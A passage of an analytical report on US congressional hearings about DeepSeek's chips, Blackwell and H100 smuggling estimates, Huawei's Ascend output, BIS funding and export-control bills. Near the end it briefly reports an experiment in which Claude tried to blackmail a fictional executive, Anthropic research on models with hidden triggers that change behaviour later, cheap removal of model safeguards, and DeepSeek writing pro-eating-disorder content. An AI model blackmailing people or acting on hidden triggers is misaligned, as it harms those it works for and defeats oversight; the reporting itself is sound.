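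The case has since grown to include charges against five people and six companies. Prosecutors charged Aperia's chief financial officer, Lim, in April 2026 and four companies on 1 July. Five days later they brought nine more charges against Wei, three of them for money laundering, according to Alkhatib's *Nvidia chips case* report (2026). On 13 November they charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, with 41 offences. Two companies in which he held senior posts had allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International, and police say he had reason to believe the servers were the proceeds of fraud. The first four people charged had not entered pleas by July (*Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud*, 2026), and no convictions had been reported by mid-November.

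If each of those servers held eight chips, a common number, they held about 7,300 in total. That is not far below the 10,000 H100s that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek, and the alleged fraud began more than a year before DeepSeek released V3. So the case could involve DeepSeek, but prosecutors have not publicly connected any of the servers to the company, and the committee had no basis for saying in April 2025 that they had.

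### What the committee asked about Nvidia

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had sent their letter on Singapore to Mike Waltz, then the national security adviser, in January 2025. They asked for strict licensing requirements on countries unwilling to crack down on shipments to China. The request was reasonable on the evidence at the time, because it did not depend on DeepSeek having received smuggled chips.

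On 16 April, the same day it published its finding on DeepSeek's chips, the committee wrote to Nvidia and demanded information about the company's sales to China and Southeast Asia. The committee said it wanted to examine "whether and how" Nvidia's chips had ended up powering DeepSeek's models.

In a letter to Lutnick on 28 January 2026, Moolenaar described some of the documents Nvidia had handed over (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). He wrote that Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek make large gains in training efficiency through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". According to an internal Nvidia report he quoted, V3 needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". Nvidia had also proposed packaging DeepSeek's model as a ready-made product for its business customers.

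On how DeepSeek got its chips, this evidence favours Nvidia's account. The only chip model Moolenaar named from the records was the H800, and he did not mention H100s. He also acknowledged that DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist when Nvidia worked with it, and that nothing in the public record identified it as a military contractor.

However, the records are weaker confirmation than they seem, because both of the quoted phrases about efficiency also appear in DeepSeek's V3 paper of December 2024. DeepSeek credits its low costs there to its own "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". Nvidia's staff may have been quoting a customer's paper to their managers. If so, the GPU-hour figure is still DeepSeek's own, and the phrase about co-design doesn't show that Nvidia took part.

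Moolenaar quoted nothing that describes specific engineering work by Nvidia, though Nvidia may well have given substantial help, since chipmakers routinely help large customers use their products. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) attributed the phrase "co-design" to Nvidia and applied it to R1. Moolenaar had encouraged the link to R1 by writing that Nvidia's support let DeepSeek "dramatically improve R1", although the training figure he quoted was for V3.

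Moolenaar complained that Nvidia's help had weakened the controls by letting DeepSeek get nearly the best available performance out of H800s. He did not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law. The policy argument is serious, because a rule that limits hardware will achieve less if the manufacturer teaches its customers to work around the limit. Unlike the argument in the 2025 report, it does not depend on smuggled chips. Moolenaar used it to ask for strict enforcement of the new rule on H200 sales, citing reports that the Chinese military had begun using DeepSeek's models.

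### The reports about Blackwell chips

Much stronger allegations of smuggling emerged after the committee's report. They concern Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which succeeded the Hopper generation that includes the H100, H800, H20 and H200. The United States does not allow exports of Blackwell chips to China.

In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* (2025) cited six unnamed people who said DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Nvidia Blackwell chips. They said buyers had the chips installed in data centres in countries where the sale was legal, and that others then took the servers apart and brought the pieces into China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), citing the same report, added that this happened after the companies that developed the equipment had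 inspected it.

Nvidia told the technology site Tom's Hardware that it had seen no substantiation of such "phantom datacenters", according to *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. "While such smuggling seems far-fetched, we pursue any tip we receive," it said. Nvidia was questioning the alleged method, not denying that DeepSeek had Blackwells. PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had denied the allegation and said it was using H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. PhoneArena gave no source for the denial, so the report carries little weight.

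A senior Trump administration official made the same basic allegation in February 2026, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, which were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia, and predicted that it would remove technical signs of the American hardware. The official would not say how the government knew about the Blackwells or how DeepSeek had obtained them. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond.

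DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations noted in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that DeepSeek had named its training chips in the V3 paper but not in the V4 report. The omission doesn't prove wrongdoing, but a company that had trained its model on lawful chips would have had good reason to say so.

One innocent explanation would be that DeepSeek trained V4 on Chinese chips. It had optimised the model for Huawei chips, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July that it had an allocation of about 16,000 of them. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that these could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and handle much of the later training. They found no proof that DeepSeek had used them for V4's pre-training, which takes most of the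 computing.

The first published technical evidence came in November, from the weights. Before training, software fills a model's weights with random numbers. A GPU calculates these from a starting number, called a seed, and the pattern also depends on how many processor cores share the work. Training changes the values but leaves faint traces of the originals. In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and core layout for patterns that matched the published weights.

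The smaller version of V4 matched Blackwell chips with 148 cores, and the larger version matched those with 152. The search was so large that some matches would arise by chance, but the best of those should reach only about 8 sigma. Sigma measures how far a result stands out from random variation. Unemployment Labs found matches of 49 to 1,385 sigma for the six Chinese models it linked to Blackwell. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Specially configured chips from AMD, another American company, could produce a similar pattern, but Unemployment Labs ruled them out for the smaller V4 and thought them very unlikely for the larger one.

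DeepSeek therefore very likely created V4 on Blackwells. Creating the initial weights is a separate step from training the model, but a developer has little reason to use different hardware for the two. Unemployment Labs estimated that the larger V4 would have needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, which fits the "several thousand" in the December report.

Nobody can tell from the weights where the chips were. If DeepSeek rented them in Malaysia, for instance, it may not have needed a smuggler. The claim that they were in China still rests only on the word of the unnamed official and The Information's six sources. They may be right, and an official with access to intelligence could know much more than he or she can publish, but nobody outside the government can check the claim.

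It is now hard to doubt that some Blackwell chips reach China illegally. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported in November that a site in China had a rack of GB300s, which are among Nvidia's most powerful products. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. He was speaking of smuggling in general, and neither report connects the chips to DeepSeek.

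### Whether this bears on R1

The Select Committee's claim that DeepSeek was trying to import banned chips had little public support in April 2025. It looks considerably better supported in December 2026, but because of V4. DeepSeek could not have trained V3, R1's base model, on several thousand Blackwells, because Nvidia had only begun delivering those chips in quantity around the time V3 came out.

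Unemployment Labs found a pattern typical of Hopper chips in V3's weights, which fits DeepSeek's statement that it used H800s. H100s would leave the same pattern, so this doesn't show whether the chips were lawful. The firm also estimated, using the same method as for V4, that training V3 took 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported. This is further evidence against the idea that training the model took 60,000 chips.

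If DeepSeek did use smuggled Blackwells in 2025, it is somewhat more likely to have bought smuggled H100s earlier. But it had less reason to do so then, because for much of 2023 it could lawfully buy H800s, a close substitute for H100s. By 2025, Nvidia could not lawfully sell China anything comparable to a Blackwell.

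## The June 2025 export-control hearing: smuggling and Huawei's output

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, by then the head of BIS, asked Congress for a larger budget at a hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee's South and Central Asia subcommittee. The official record is the House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget* (2025), subtitled "Export Controls and the AI Arms Race". Members had moved on from DeepSeek's own chips to how many restricted chips China was getting illegally and how many it could make itself.

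### What members asked

Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who chairs the subcommittee, opened by quoting a complaint by DeepSeek's founder about bans on advanced chips. He concluded that Chinese AI lacked American technology, not talent, and said the Chinese Communist Party was "working around the clock to steal chips", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Statement* (2025). Kessler agreed that adversaries were "very good at finding ways around the rules, and that's happening", as Zafar reported in *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Kessler's reported answers did not estimate how many chips smugglers had moved.

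A month earlier President Trump had announced deals to supply AI chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked whether either government had signed an agreement to keep Chinese entities from obtaining the technology or using it remotely. Kessler replied that both were "very much aware" of American security requirements, and that BIS would consider security before it approved any export. He did not say that either had signed an agreement. His point about approval was more substantial because BIS can attach conditions to a licence, though someone must then check that the customer complies.

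Kessler said there was "a lot more to be done" to bring allies' export controls into line with American ones, and that the remaining gaps were helping adversaries develop their technology.

The two parties mostly agreed on the budget. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that Kamlager-Dove supported the increase but objected that the administration also wanted to cut the National Science Foundation's funding for chip research by 54 per cent. "We can't just slow China down," she said. Jefferson Shreve, an Indiana Republican, announced his own bill to strengthen BIS.

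### How analysts estimate smuggling

Smuggled chips don't appear in border records, so estimates have to start from the smuggling that is discovered. The best-known estimate is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the same month. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Fist had testified in April about DeepSeek's costs.

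They drew on news investigations and online advertisements. One broker had reportedly arranged an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip, by helping the Chinese buyer set up a shell company in Malaysia. The broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre to satisfy any Nvidia inspectors, and the chips left for China some weeks later.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards:

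$$(57 \times 1{,}200) + (75 \times 400) = 98{,}400$$

This matches their statement that the listings imply a stock of around 100,000 chips. But only one of the sites gave stock figures, and it did so only sometimes. The two researchers also thought some listings were probably fake.

The main estimate came from a probabilistic model of two smuggling routes. The part covering sales inside China multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reused that part and gave ranges of 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. On the logarithmic scale the model uses, the midpoints are about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips each, or just under 120,000 chips in total. The central figure therefore depends heavily on how many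 chips a typical vendor sells, and the evidence for that is a handful of interviews.

Grunewald and Fist described their result as a distribution of possible outcomes, not a sum of confirmed cases, but their wording did not always reflect this. In one passage they say it is more likely than not that the number exceeded 100,000, which fits a median of 140,000. In another they say the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000, which is hard to reconcile with a range that begins at 10,000. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, then omitted the range and wrote that an estimated 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, had reached China. The median alone is easier to use in a five-minute exchange with a witness, but it makes a rough guess look like a count. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, was more careful in April 2026, when he said that estimates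 ran from tens of thousands of chips to several hundred thousand (*Chairman Moolenaar’s Opening Statement*, 2026).

Two weeks later Epoch AI published a larger estimate, covering all smuggling up to the end of 2025. It counted in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its computing power, and used two methods. The first was the CNAS method of counting vendors and sales. The second started from cases in which prosecutors or journalists had alleged that chips left the lawful supply chain, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of the smuggling had been detected, within a range of 10 to 80 per cent, partly by analogy with detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true share were an eighth, the same cases would imply twice as much smuggling.

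| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates agree more closely than their ranges suggest, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used the CNAS assumptions about vendors. The newer evidence is Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, which totals about 157,000 chips, 130,000 of them from two cases.

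The larger case concerns the server maker Super Micro. In March 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against three people, including the company's co-founder Wally Liaw, over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers. Moolenaar said the accused used a hair dryer to remove serial-number labels and stuck them on dummy servers, which they showed to American inspectors after the real ones had gone to China. Epoch AI put the scheme at about 80,000 chips, but noted that prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Journalists reported the gap of 50,000, and nobody has proved where those chips went.

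Much of this alleged smuggling took place in 2025, so it cannot confirm the estimate for 2024. The remaining cases, including the Singapore prosecutions, add up to fewer than 30,000 chips. But the Super Micro charges make the upper half of the CNAS range easier to believe, because the alleged scheme was several times larger than the biggest vendor in the model. They also weaken Nvidia's earlier position. In Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026), a critic said the company had "insisted for years that there's no evidence of chip smuggling". Nvidia replied that diversion was "a losing proposition", partly because the company does not service diverted systems.

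Huizenga was therefore right in June 2025 that smuggling was a serious problem, and the evidence for it has grown. The number of chips smuggled remains very uncertain. Epoch AI's central estimate is that they supplied about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. At the low end of its range, they would be a useful supplement to the chips China bought lawfully or made itself.

### Huawei's 200,000 chips

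The most quoted answer of the hearing was about Huawei, whose Ascend chips compete with Nvidia's. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had recently said China could make about 200,000 AI chips. Huizenga asked whether this was the government's formal assessment, and whether it meant Huawei's chips or all Chinese AI chips. Kessler replied more narrowly than Lutnick had, saying that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", according to the Reuters text in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He expected most or all of those chips to go to companies in China.

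The figure left out other Chinese chip designers. It was also a June forecast of capacity, not a count of chips delivered. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, called it "a surprisingly small number" and asked how China was closing the gap. Kessler answered in general terms that American policy was to spread American chips abroad and keep American technology out of Huawei's chips. He also warned members against "a false sense of security", saying China was investing heavily and catching up quickly.

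Press accounts of the hearing mention no question about where Huawei's chips came from, though this turned out to matter most. Huawei's leading chip, the Ascend 910C, joins two dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had produced between two and three million of these dies that reached Huawei through an intermediary. At his nomination hearing in February, Kessler had already called a report of TSMC's production for Huawei "a huge concern", according to Freifeld.

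Grunewald and Fist calculated what Huawei could do with the stockpile if a quarter of the chips failed during assembly:

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{2} \times 0.75 = 750{,}000 \qquad \frac{3{,}000{,}000}{2} \times 0.75 = 1{,}125{,}000$$

So Huawei already had the silicon for roughly four to six times as many chips as Kessler said it could produce that year. Members have since given different figures for the same stock. Moolenaar wrote in December 2025 of nearly three million "chips", by which he must have meant dies. Huizenga spoke of components for 1.5 million chips in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026). That is three million dies at two per chip, with no allowance for failures.

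Outside estimates of Huawei's output were higher than Kessler's. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei would make about 800,000 Ascend chips that year, largely from stockpiled dies, and Bloomberg reported plans that implied about 300,000 of the 910C alone. The next month TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found that key components of the 910C came from TSMC and from the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025).

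Kessler's figure of 200,000 may have been too high if he meant chips made from Chinese silicon. Huizenga said in February 2026 that it was unclear whether Huawei had produced any AI chips without the TSMC stockpile. Most people, however, understood the figure as a forecast of how many chips Huawei could supply to Chinese customers, a reading that Kessler's remark about deliveries encouraged. As that kind of forecast, it was probably much too low.

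### Why counting chips misleads

Even an exact count would have said little about China's position, because AI chips differ so much in power. A better measure multiplies the number of each type, $n_i$, by its performance, $p_i$, and adds up the results:

$$C = \sum_i n_i\, p_i$$

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund compared Huawei's "only 200,000" chips with an estimated Chinese demand for 1.8 million H20s, a ratio of 1 to 9. But on paper a 910C has about 0.8 times the computing power of an H100, and an H20 has about 0.15 times. By computing power, the comparison is therefore 160,000 H100-equivalents to 270,000, or about 1 to 1.7. Inference depends more on memory bandwidth, which is somewhat higher on an H20 than on a 910C, so by that measure the ratio is about 1 to 11. The group also presented Kessler's upper limit for one year as what Huawei can produce "annually".

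Supporters of export controls generally liked the number because it suggested that the controls were working. Bloomberg Law's headline, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025), made the same connection. Those who wanted to sell China more chips could cite the other half of Kessler's answer, that China was catching up quickly, and by December 2025 they could also cite a larger estimate. According to a Bloomberg report that Moolenaar quoted, White House officials weighing the sale of H200s considered estimates that Huawei would be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. They had also found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72.

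Moolenaar replied that Huawei's system needed more than five times as many chips. Each system's name includes its chip count, 384 for Huawei's and 72 for the other. A company with plenty of chips can make up for their weakness by linking more of them together, though this uses much more electricity. If chips are scarce, using more in each system means building fewer systems. Moolenaar was right that total computing power matters more than the speed of one cabinet. His doubt that China could make the 910C at scale "or even at all" was less well supported, since part of his evidence was an article on an investment website about Huawei's next design.

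In April 2026 Moolenaar adjusted for performance himself. Huawei had announced that it would make 750,000 of a newer chip, the 950PR, and he said this came to less than a week of American production. By Huawei's specifications, a 950PR has about half the 8-bit computing power of an H100, so 750,000 of them equal about 375,000 H100s. Based on Epoch AI's figures, the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If American companies added another 22 million in 2026, they would add about 420,000 a week, so his comparison is plausible, though most of their chips are made in Taiwan.

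### BIS's staff and budget

When Kessler testified in June 2025, BIS had 12 export control officers abroad, who visit foreign companies to check whether controlled goods are where they should be. Kessler wanted 30 officers abroad and nearly 200 more enforcement agents in the United States. Grunewald and Fist reported that only six officers covered East, South and Southeast Asia, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. As of May 2024, BIS reportedly had two Mandarin speakers on staff.

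Kessler asked for $303 million, 59 per cent more than the $191 million that Congress had provided for 2025. The administration had cut $20 million from that sum in March, so the request was 77 per cent more than BIS actually had, as Export Compliance Daily explained in *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). The House bill backed the request. In July 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee approved only $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). Huizenga complained in February 2026 that the Senate had agreed to an increase of just 23 per cent.

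Kessler appeared before the Foreign Affairs Committee again in July 2026. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, said his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He asked Congress to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and the number of positions from 299 to 669. He also wanted to station 65 enforcement officials overseas, up from 25. The 25 may include jobs other than the export control officers he had counted in 2025, so BIS had not necessarily doubled the number of those officers. Legis1 reported that members of both parties pressed him about gaps in enforcement.

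Kessler cited a rise in penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025 as evidence that enforcement had improved. It had, but the settlements he listed involved chipmaking equipment, design software and automotive technology, and only the Super Micro indictment concerned AI chips. Fines also work best on companies with American assets, and a broker can set up a new shell company in Malaysia for a few thousand dollars.

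### The Chip Security Act

Members looked for a remedy that would not depend on a few dozen inspectors. In May 2025, Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, had introduced the Chip Security Act. The original draft would have required restricted AI chips to contain a location verification mechanism, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Congress Urged to Pass Two Bills to Tighten Chip Export Controls* (2025).

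The method that researchers usually propose relies on timing. A trusted server in a known place sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, which shows that this particular chip answered. The server measures how long the exchange took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of $t$ milliseconds limits the chip's distance $d$ in kilometres:

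$$d \leq \frac{200\,t}{2} = 100\,t$$

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds, it is at most 800 kilometres away. The nearest part of China is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be in China. Unlike satellite positioning, this method works indoors, and the chip's owner can't fake a faster signal.

However, the owner can easily delay the signal. A late response might come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Kuala Lumpur with a bad connection. A smuggled chip can also be kept offline so that it never responds. The method can therefore prove that a chip is outside China, but it can't prove that a chip is there. In practice, it would produce a list of chips whose locations can no longer be verified. BIS could use that list to send its few officers to the right data centres and trace the serial numbers to whoever sold the chips.

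Such a check would have made the deceptions in the known cases harder. An inspector may accept a dummy server with a genuine label, but a dummy does not contain the chip's key. Chips that sat in a rented Malaysian data centre until the inspectors left would have missed their next check after moving. But if someone extracted a chip's key, they could answer the check from a computer near the server while the chip ran in China. The method also can't detect remote access, so a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents would pass every time.

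The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He added that they never put anything in writing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

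Nvidia's own conduct supports Foster. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that foreign companies that rent out its chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. The announcement shows that tracking honest customers is feasible, but not how well the software would resist someone determined to remove it or feed it false data.

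Nvidia's objection on security is stronger. In August 2025 it argued that building backdoors or remote off switches into chips would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. Chinese regulators had already summoned the company over suspected backdoors in the H20. A location check doesn't need an off switch, because the chip only has to respond to a query. But any new function adds some risk, and foreign customers may not trust American assurances about what data their chips send.

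The bill has become more flexible since 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version allows several kinds of "chip security mechanism", including periodic visits to the customer's site, and lets the Commerce Department choose among them. The department could therefore carry out the law without timing signals. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner who expects an inspection can move incriminating equipment first. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that this weakness is real.

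Another approach would secure the supply chain instead of the chip. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the government certify distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies with digital records. This would make shipments harder to divert on their way to the buyer. It would do less to stop a buyer who receives the chips lawfully and sends them on later. Repeated location checks are meant to catch that kind of transfer.

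Huizenga's bill would make smuggling riskier and easier to trace, but it would not recover chips already in China. He promised too much in February 2026 when he said that with the bill DeepSeek "can never again use the black market" to get the chips it needs. He and Cotton had more sensibly conceded that "no tool is foolproof" in a letter urging the administration to begin some of the measures before Congress acted.

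In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach the bill and two other export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China's government denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed. Congress had not voted on the defence bill by 5 December. If the final text keeps the deadline in the March version, the Commerce Department will have a year after enactment to require the checks.

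## The Select Committee's June 2025 hearing on AI and authoritarian states

On 25 June 2025, ten weeks after publishing its report on DeepSeek, the House Select Committee held a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who helped launch the Pentagon's AI centre; and Jack Clark, a co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek. Members asked little about DeepSeek or how its models were built, although the committee had investigated DeepSeek and Clark's company trains similar models.

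### What members asked about

The official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on China, 2025), lists 16 members as present. Fourteen of them asked questions during the 100-minute hearing.

| Subject of the questions | Number of members | Who they were |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips or export controls | 3 | Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar, Torres |
| Another subject that touched on chips | 2 | Hinson, Johnson |
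| DeepSeek | 2 | Hinson, Krishnamoorthi |
| How distillation works | 0 | None |
| Only other matters | 9 | Brown, Carson, Dunn, Khanna, LaHood, Moran, Moulton, Nunn, Tokuda |

Raja Krishnamoorthi and Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, appear twice because they asked about both chips and DeepSeek. Dusty Johnson of South Dakota asked whether putting data centres abroad was risky, which partly concerns where chips end up.

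The other nine members asked about a wide range of subjects. Darin LaHood and Seth Moulton asked about the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress was then debating. Shontel Brown and Ro Khanna raised concerns about jobs. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail a fictional executive. These subjects suited a hearing about American leadership in AI, but they had little to do with the committee's four findings on DeepSeek.

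The word "distilled" occurs once in the transcript, in the chairman's opening statement. Nobody asked Clark whether Anthropic had caught DeepSeek extracting Claude's answers, though he was the only witness who could have found out. Anthropic published such an accusation eight months later. It is unclear how much the company knew in June 2025.

### Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi on DeepSeek

John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, said without qualification that DeepSeek "used distilled U.S. models to advance its own platform". In April his committee had called distillation "highly likely", and the strongest public evidence that DeepSeek had extracted answers from American models did not appear until 2026.

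His wording was also muddled. A distilled model is one trained on another model's outputs, so taken literally the phrase describes something DeepSeek did openly when it used R1's answers to train two small models built on Meta's Llama. He presumably meant that DeepSeek had distilled American companies' models without permission.

Moolenaar added that DeepSeek was "now linked to" censorship, propaganda and military use. The military claim was new and had some basis. PYMNTS, a business news site, cited a Reuters report that a senior US official had determined that DeepSeek might be supporting China's military and intelligence services. "Linked to" is a fair description of that report, though its source was a single official.

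Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, said that DeepSeek "is sending our data straight into the hands of the CCP". He later displayed a line from DeepSeek's privacy policy stating that the company stores the information it collects on servers in China. The line is good evidence of where the data goes, but not evidence that the Chinese Communist Party has received any. That claim is an inference from Chinese law, which obliges companies to help the state's intelligence services. The worry is reasonable, but Krishnamoorthi described it as already happening.

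The privacy policy also applies only to the services DeepSeek runs, not to downloaded weights. Krishnamoorthi did not make this distinction, which Mike Kennedy had raised at the Science Committee's hearing in April.

Clark then compared Claude with DeepSeek. His staff had asked both for a blog post promoting anorexia or bulimia. Claude refused, and DeepSeek wrote one. Clark said that DeepSeek tests its models for conformity with party doctrine and "does not do safety interventions beyond that". This was too strong, because DeepSeek's R1 paper of January 2025 described a round of reinforcement learning aimed partly at harmlessness. The staff's test suggests that this training did not work well on eating disorders, but the test was a single prompt, and chatbots can respond differently to the same prompt on another day.

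Unlike the data problem, this one comes with the weights. But whoever holds the weights can retrain the model to refuse such requests, or to stop refusing them. The House Homeland Security Committee wrote in its 2026 report with the Select Committee that someone could remove the safeguards from a newer Chinese model, made by Zhipu, with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The same is true of any open-weight model, including American ones.

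### The No Adversarial AI Act

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced a bill during the hearing to keep AI from China and other hostile countries out of the federal government. LaHood and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, joined them as sponsors. Krishnamoorthi argued for the bill by saying that the government "should not be sending our data to China, full stop".

The draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) has a different test, based on who made the model rather than where the data goes. The Federal Acquisition Security Council would list any AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary", and agencies would consider removing what was on the list. The bill would still apply if an agency ran R1 on its own computers in Virginia, with no connection to China.

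So Krishnamoorthi's argument supports a narrower bill than the one he was introducing. A separate Senate bill is closer to what he argued for. According to the summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, it covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent. It might well not cover an agency that ran the model weights itself.

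A better argument for the wider test came up at the hearing, though no one applied it to the bill. Dunn asked whether Chinese AI could behave one way for six months and then another. Clark said yes, citing Anthropic's research on hidden triggers, which Tim Fist had described to the Science Committee in April. Clark estimated that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to test a single model for this. Few agencies could do that for every model they use. Excluding models by origin takes much less work, although it will also exclude harmless ones.

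The bill was weaker than its sponsors made it sound. Krishnamoorthi said that it would "prohibit" the federal government from using Chinese and Russian models. The draft requires each agency to "review and consider for exclusion and removal" the AI on the list, so an agency could consider a model and keep it. An agency could also approve an exception for research, testing, counterterrorism or counterintelligence, or to protect a critical function. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that agencies would first need approval from Congress and the Office of Management and Budget, but the draft requires agencies only to notify both in writing.

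The bill tells agencies to use a legal power that has existed since 2018, section 4713 of title 41. The bill mainly added a public list and a duty to consult it.

The bill's definitions also leave a gap. The bill calls for a list of AI made by a "foreign adversary", which it defines only as a country. A second term, "foreign adversary entity", covers companies with headquarters in such a country and companies in which its people or firms hold at least 20 per cent, but the instruction to make the list does not use that term. DeepSeek is a private company, so its lawyers could argue that it does not belong on the list. The sponsors clearly meant to include it, and adding the word "entity" to the instruction would have settled the matter.

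The bill is harder to apply to modified models. It does not say whether Perplexity, an American company, or DeepSeek counts as the developer of Perplexity's retrained version of R1. The chairmen of the two House committees described the same difficulty in November 2026, writing that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They compared this with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American networks, although inspectors can find physical equipment more easily than a modified model.

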